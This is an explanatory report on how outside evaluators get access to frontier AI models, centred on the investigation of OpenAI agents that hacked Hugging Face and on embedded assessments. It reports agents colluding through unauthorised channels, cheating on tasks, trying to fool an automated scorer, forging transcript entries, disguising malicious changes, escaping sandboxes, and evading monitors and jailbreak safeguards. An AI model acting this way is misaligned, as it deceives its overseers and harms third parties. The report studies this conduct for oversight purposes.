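The two companies also did joint security work with both institutes that year. Anthropic said it had let the institutes test its systems with and without safeguards. OpenAI said CAISI, the renamed US institute, had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A company that wants a problem solved can evidently act very fast through contacts made for routine testing.

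### How much time private evaluators got

The private evaluators of o3 were also short of time. METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given any evaluator was more than two weeks, but it did not choose the option for more than three weeks. The EU's code of practice suggests a longer period, 20 business days.

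OpenAI let evaluators of o3 send more queries than ordinary customers could, but it still set a limit. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported giving evaluators more than three weeks of access with no limit on queries. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat deeper access for GPT-5. Evaluators working on hacking and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought directly. OpenAI says this let them spot deception or sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. The institutes' 2024 reports describe no comparable access to o1.

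OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with private evaluators. The terms make an unreleased model's outputs confidential, along with any work an evaluator produces by using the model. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, and one lets researchers publish freely about results from the publicly available version. But an evaluator who found something alarming in an unreleased model would generally need OpenAI's approval before warning the public.

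OpenAI used a different arrangement for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It ran experiments to learn how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user fine-tuned it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results and asked for criticism. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure. In an emergency, a company could do the same with experiments it had already run. Reviewers would need far less computing power than if they ran the experiments themselves, but they would have to trust the company's records.

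### GPT-5.5 and the repair nobody outside could check

By April 2026, the models had become much better at hacking. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. After six hours of expert work, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards on many different requests.

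OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. But the UK institute could not properly test the final version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepted that the repaired safeguards might well work and that OpenAI's monitoring of users also gave some protection.

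Despite the criticism, government testing was of some use, since the institute found a serious flaw in less than a working day and OpenAI responded to it. But the institute lacked time to test again. Suppose evaluators have 14 days, find a flaw on day 9, and get a repaired version on day 13. They have one day left to check whether the repair created a new flaw or blocked only the exact method they reported. An agreement designed for emergencies would give evaluators a fixed period for testing after each repair as well as before release.

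### Who gets to use an unreleased model?

Anthropic, by contrast, did not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that same month, because of the model's hacking abilities. It made the model available only to selected organisations, all of them in the US except the UK institute, according to Transformer. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they had fallen behind.

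Access was uneven even within the US government. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos, although the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, reportedly had no access, even though its specialists had helped test o1 less than two years earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI still made the final decisions about what to release and when.

The White House then sought a larger role. President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 3 August, officials said they had finished a framework for this voluntary review. They did not release the framework or say how they would measure a model or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary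 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether officials would only see a model early or would also help decide who else could use it. If officials could veto users, they could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but also from independent researchers whose findings might embarrass the government or the company. The order asks for cooperation, and whether any law could compel it is a separate question.

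### The two institutes since 2024

The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI and shifted its emphasis away from safety. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An earlier appointee had lasted only days. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

By November, the US institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

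Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared officials might tone down unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and more money would help in an emergency. But the centre would be a poor judge of a dispute between the public and an AI company if nobody outside the government could read its findings.

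The UK institute is in a stronger position. It has a much larger budget, it had access to Mythos, and its findings on GPT-5.5 became public. But it depends on companies based mostly in another country, and it has no right to see a final version unless they grant it.

### What an emergency team could use

Suppose a company that already works with one of the institutes discovers that an unreleased model has been deceiving its testers. The two sides know whom to call and have a way to share unreleased models. The institute has staff who can handle sensitive material, and it has private tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. It could probably start sending prompts within the week, without the contracts and security checks that a new evaluator would need.

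The institute's ready-made tests would be less useful if the model were deceiving people, because the 2024 tests measured models' abilities in hacking, biology and software, and neither report covers deception. To find out why the model was deceiving people, the institute would want activations, checkpoints and the right to fine-tune. The published terms of the 2024 agreements don't entitle it to any of these, so it would have to negotiate for them during the crisis. Even the basic promise of access might not help, because it concerns models awaiting release and the company might now decide not to release this one.

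The agreements would be better suited to an incident involving a public model, because they also cover access after release. The institutes had planned longer tests of models already in use, partly because a few weeks of testing cannot reveal everything that millions of users will find. But an investigation also needs logs and the exact version of the model that caused the harm, and NIST's announcement mentions neither.

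The institutes would also soon run short of staff. The US centre was small even before its leaders began to leave, and a serious incident could involve several companies at once. The centre can borrow specialists from other agencies, as it did for o1. University researchers have no similar way to join, because each memorandum is between one company and the institute, and NIST announced no provision for others. The company and the institute could agree in advance on a way to include them, for example by naming outside specialists whom the institute may bring in.

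## What access did investigators get after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI asked private researchers to investigate after its agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. It let three of them read the agents' raw reasoning on its premises, initially for two days and later extended to six. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, and the questions they had agreed to answer did not cover how training had produced its behavior.

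### The attack

On 7 July, after a short pause to deal with a security breach, OpenAI resumed testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

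ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the programs in the intended way. Agents stuck on these programs looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave each other messages on an internal server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

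The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might have useful information. On 11 July, agents broke into its systems, and about 700 took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

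OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To find out why the agents acted as they did, investigators needed the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which were on OpenAI's servers.

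### The terms

METR, the non-profit evaluator, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them under contract to METR. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
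4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. All other questions were out of scope, including how far the agents got into anyone's systems, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company handled the incident.

OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents had first gained full control of the internal server on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. But nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

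METR took no payment but accepted free API credits, and its team used about $400,000 worth to analyse the data. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. METR reported no such removal. The arrangement gives readers some protection, but in a dispute METR could have told them only that something important was missing, not what it was.

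### What the investigators could use

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's customers cannot see. They also had a copy of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search them for particular kinds of behaviour and pick out passages for a person to check. OpenAI's filters against hacking initially interfered with this work, so the company provided a version of the model without them, which METR calls crucial to its work. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team could process per minute. An investigation of this size needs a powerful model with reduced safeguards as a research tool, even if nobody examines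 that model's internals.

### What OpenAI withheld or limited

The investigators could not run the model they were asking about. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July, four days before it reached the agreement with METR.

Locking away the model after it hacked Hugging Face was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. The investigators could not test whether the model would still attack if it had a stricter instruction, a solvable task or an easy way to alert a human. OpenAI kept copies of the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run these experiments in a sealed environment.

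The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request each dataset and rely on OpenAI staff to extract it, so they could ask only for records they had reason to think existed. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

OpenAI set tighter limits on what the team could publish. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked several phrases as guesses because they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

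The final analysis relied on transcripts and messages, not activations or gradients. The investigators could read what the agents wrote about their motives, but without access to the main model, they could not check these statements against its internal representations or test the effects of changing those representations.

### What each return visit repaired

The investigators had planned for one visit of two days. They made three, and their picture of the incident changed each time.

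| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, later 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message-board entries | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Processing limit, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| Share of relevant activity in the transcripts | Unknown | Roughly 30% | A little over 90% |

There are many more entries than messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

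During the investigators' first visit, OpenAI began by giving them transcripts it had selected. They asked for more, and the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. They left without knowing how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how much was missing. In their draft of 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited them back to clear up these doubts. Before they returned, METR proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

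During their second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. They worked out approximate times for the agents' actions, decoded many of the shared files and began to trace messages to the agents that had written and read them.

The investigators also traced messages to estimate how much was missing from their transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those 15 to a writer in their transcripts. That is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. The team had therefore based its second draft on a minority of the activity it was supposed to explain. OpenAI gathered more transcripts and invited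 the investigators back again.

On the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, a method the investigators could understand and check. They drew another 100 random messages and found the likely author of 99. With a sample that small, the share across all messages could be as low as about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that they cover a little over 90% of the activity.

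With the extra transcripts, the investigators also discovered that some agents had forged entries in their own transcripts to show one command while running another. An earlier search for deception in only 10 to 30 transcripts had missed this. On the third visit, the team found forged entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the forgeries appeared to be small tests.

The investigators also realised that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents. A report based on the first two visits would have left out the forgeries and much of how the agents were organised.

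METR submitted its expanded report on 19 August, and OpenAI returned its last redactions five days later. Both organisations published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen or checked OpenAI's report beforehand.

### What the investigators established

The agents' prompt made clear that hacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. It told them to use only the specified flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, so the public has to rely on METR's description of it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

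Some agents had ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another, the one that had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents also cooperated more than their tasks required. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help other agents cheat. When one agent hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its chances were already ruined and the experiment could save hundreds of others.

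Access to the raw reasoning helped most in working out the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. Its AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

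The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the motives overlap. But if METR is right, many agents were trying to defeat the system that judged them, which is more worrying than copying answers. Most of the deception the investigators described targeted automated checks. The clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

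The two reports also appear to disagree about the forgeries. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR found forged entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The reports may be describing different logs or different attempts. If a monitor did rely on a forged record, it could miss what an agent actually did.

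### How far the findings can be trusted

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described one of the malicious changes at Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that this description might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

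GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, helped investigate it. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company might have had less in common with the agents, although it could still have made mistakes. People could check some of the work, but the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often had to accept their findings without checking them. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without the AI analysts.

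The agents may also have damaged the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted or changed much, because it saw several failed attempts to do so and little reason for them to try, but it had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to check this. In a future incident, investigators would be better off with records that agents cannot reach, copied as soon as anyone notices a problem.

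### What only OpenAI has examined

OpenAI studied how training had produced the behaviour, but the investigators did not. The company used AI to search the reasoning and outputs of millions of past training and test runs. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

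It found a similar pattern in how agents communicated. OpenAI trains models to work together through an official tool, and it believes some then learned to improvise other channels when they did not have it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during one training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of it. A rise in cheating during training does not show which rewards caused it, or whether removing them would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. METR did not assess that claim or any of OpenAI's other planned remedies.

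The investigation's scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although there was already evidence that it was. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR's team received one transcript from June and none from the July break-in at OpenAI.

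As a result, independent investigators have largely not examined the company's own conduct. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing its procedures. It also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike advised OpenAI and its lawyers, so its role differed from that of a team that sets out to inform the public.

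### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had described a more ambitious investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

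In such an investigation, researchers would first establish what the agents did and why, much as the Hugging Face team tried to do. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and check whether the company's planned changes would remove it.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the Hugging Face team had |
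|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
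| For the most thorough investigations, models retrained without parts of the data | Outside the agreed questions |

Searching the training data could show how often a model had practised something similar and whether it was rewarded. Retraining could test whether that practice affected its behaviour. For example, if investigators suspected that rewarding agents for breaking out of their test environments had taught the model to attack Hugging Face, they would remove those examples, repeat that part of the training and run the original tasks again. If the new model attacked just as often, they would have to look for another cause.

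METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was of this narrower kind. The danger is that a company treats such an inquiry as the whole investigation, especially once public attention has moved on.

The proposed list, as The Decoder reports it, includes the ability to run models but does not mention activations. Investigators with that access could still learn a lot, because how a model behaves when its instructions are changed is strong evidence about its motives. Activations would become more important if agents stopped writing down their plans. In July, the agents discussed their cheating openly in their chains of thought, and even those that wanted to forge their transcripts did not try to falsify their reasoning.

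### A good precedent?

Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. Some objected that OpenAI had let only three people examine one week of a much longer series of events, and had excluded the most important questions. Others disputed that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI could redact the report, decide whether to invite the same people again, and still tell the public that outsiders had looked into the matter. One suggestion was to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

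METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. It valued being able to start while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and praised the company's staff for answering questions during a busy period. It also cited the raw transcripts and high processing limits it was given, which few outsiders have ever had.

METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It says this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

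The return visits are some evidence that the investigation was sincere. OpenAI repeated the test that exposed the gap in its own data, then supplied over a thousand more transcripts, which made the incident look worse. If it had wanted only a quick endorsement, it could have published the first draft. But OpenAI decided whether to allow each return visit, and the investigators had no way to insist.

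The critics have a stronger case on independence, and METR's own admission supports it. An investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften a report even if the company never asks. METR deserves credit for saying so, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter. The investigation's scope is a more serious problem because it left the company that trained the model to investigate the causes of the attack. Other companies could follow this precedent and reasonably claim to have met the same standard without letting an outsider examine training.

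A better arrangement would settle some of these terms before anything goes wrong. A company could promise in advance that investigators will choose their own questions and have a fixed period to publish, with redactions only for security risks and a short list of trade secrets. It could also agree to preserve any model involved in an incident so that investigators can run it in isolation. This would give the company less opportunity to punish an unwelcome report with worse terms next time.

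### Other incidents in 2026

It is unclear whether outsiders got comparable access after OpenAI's other incidents that year. These include an agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal and the events that led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The Hugging Face agreement covered only one incident, so it gave METR no right to investigate the others.

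Anthropic searched its own records and found four security tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In August it discovered the fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached other organisations' systems in January. Outside investigators could not have known to ask for the transcripts during those seven months.

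## What access do outside evaluators have inside the companies now?

By early December 2026, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed on narrower projects with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In an emergency, these evaluators could start work sooner than others because the companies already know them and have signed agreements with them. But OpenAI's agreements cover particular models and questions, which may not be the ones that matter in an emergency, and only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing a model's internals.

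*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work an embedded assessment. Outsiders get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The access should match what the company gives its own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and Charnock also led the work on the three access levels.

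### The first placements

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitors, which an outsider with an API account could not have tested. The assessment covered only part of the monitoring, so it does not show how many weaknesses were left, but finding some took very little outside effort.

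In May, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared models and raw reasoning with METR, but METR needed their approval for what it disclosed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that report for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, an evaluator with only the model cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover everywhere staff use it, or what happens after a monitor raises an alarm.

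METR's next placement was the Hugging Face investigation. Like the March pilot, it was short and involved very few people.

### The September pledges

In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that from late August, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that AI companies follow the safety practices they announce. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

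Apollo published its case for such access on 29 September. Outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argued that this testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo also cited evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

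The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for this work, also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them to be credible. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

On 22 September, OpenAI named four areas for safety assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is a poor rule for a crisis in which the public needs a warning, unless the evaluators can shorten it.

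### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessment team has. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

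This is the broadest access that any company has publicly described giving to outside evaluators. It may still not include activations, since that depends on which tools the risk team uses. If the team only reads transcripts and test results, METR could have the same access and still be unable to fit a probe.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories the two have defined in advance. Sizov reports that these include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

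METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

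METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts cannot see this evidence, so they cannot check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

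Anthropic's redaction rights in this assessment also look wider than those it announced in October. METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just a few predefined categories. The two organisations may have arranged this assessment under separate terms. The wider rights would matter a great deal in an emergency, because almost all the useful information would be non-public.

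Despite these limits, the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An outside team can evidently alert the public to a change inside a company even when the team has to withhold most of its best evidence.

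Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is often hard to repeat, since outsiders can't rerun any search METR makes of Anthropic's internal records.

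### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. It said each would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what the assessment required. These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

| | Size of the project | Main question | What the assessors can inspect |
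|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software | What is going wrong in training runs? | Model internals |
| METR | Two assessments, one agreed only provisionally | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
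| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo Research planned to test four claims: that training does not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not prompt them to do so, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the models' successors matter too, since a model might try to influence how its developer trains the next one.

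Apollo needs records of what OpenAI rewarded and a series of checkpoints to test the claim about training, and a large number of records from ordinary work to test the claim about internal use. Suppose models attempted subversion in one of every 10,000 internal sessions. An assessor who read 1,000 sessions chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a case (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). Apollo would therefore have to search far more sessions or rely on OpenAI's monitors to select them, and the monitors may have missed the most skilful attempts.

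Apollo knows OpenAI's models well from earlier joint work. It stress-tested OpenAI's training to prevent scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims of its own. It also studied reinforcement learning, in which a system scores a model's attempts and rewards the good ones. It found that as this training proceeds, models can increasingly favour what the scorer rewards over what the user asked for. METR later gave a similar account of the Hugging Face attack, in which many agents were preoccupied with the automated scorer.

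**METR** will study one run of this kind, the largest OpenAI has done. According to the OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments within that run. It can also sample from checkpoints (run them on prompts), which is a real improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, where METR could not run the main model. For example, it could give an early and a late checkpoint from the run the same unsolvable task and compare how often each one cheats. The second assessment would examine OpenAI's monitors and follow a stress test that the two organisations had recently completed.

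**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, instead of starting with its own tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists at least one internal-only model among the models Transluce can use, and Transluce may run some of its own tools on them. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

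Goodfire sells interpretability software and will use it on OpenAI's models. It is the only one of the four assessors whose published task clearly involves activations. The descriptions of the others list models, checkpoints, transcripts and records. With these, an assessor can test behaviour and follow how it develops during training, but cannot fit a probe or steer a model. None of the four descriptions mentions letting an assessor take away a copy of the weights. Apollo is to receive the "tools and compute" for independent testing, which might include work on activations if OpenAI agreed.

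Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though it also plans to publish some. So Goodfire, the assessor best placed to examine what a model is computing, has the weakest duty to tell the public about it. Apollo and Transluce, whose main product is a public report, may have to judge from a model's reasoning and behaviour whether it recognised that it was being tested.

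### Interviews, publication and disputes

According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

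Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed. The return visits in the Hugging Face investigation support this, because the team understood its data much better after talking to OpenAI's staff. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. After an incident, those messages could show when staff first noticed a problem and what they decided to do, which the model's own records cannot show.

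Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake. But an employee who wants to warn Apollo about a manager's decision must first get onto the approved list, and OpenAI must then confirm the warning.

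OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report under similar terms. It must show OpenAI the report before release, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency".

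Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, a restriction that would matter more in a crisis. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so Transluce could have studied it but not published the results. The complete report would still have gone to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. It normally starts with its contact at OpenAI and then goes to executives and the committee, but it can also approach the committee directly. Transluce therefore has more recourse than METR had that summer, when METR's main remedy was to tell readers that something important was missing. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an appeal takes time that investigators may not have.

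OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period restricts what people can do after an assignment, such as working for a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend such periods to protect trade secrets, because evaluators on site will come across sensitive information unrelated to their task. As a result, a small evaluator may be unable to send a specialist who has just finished an assignment at one company to a similar incident at another.

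### The argument over Apollo's access

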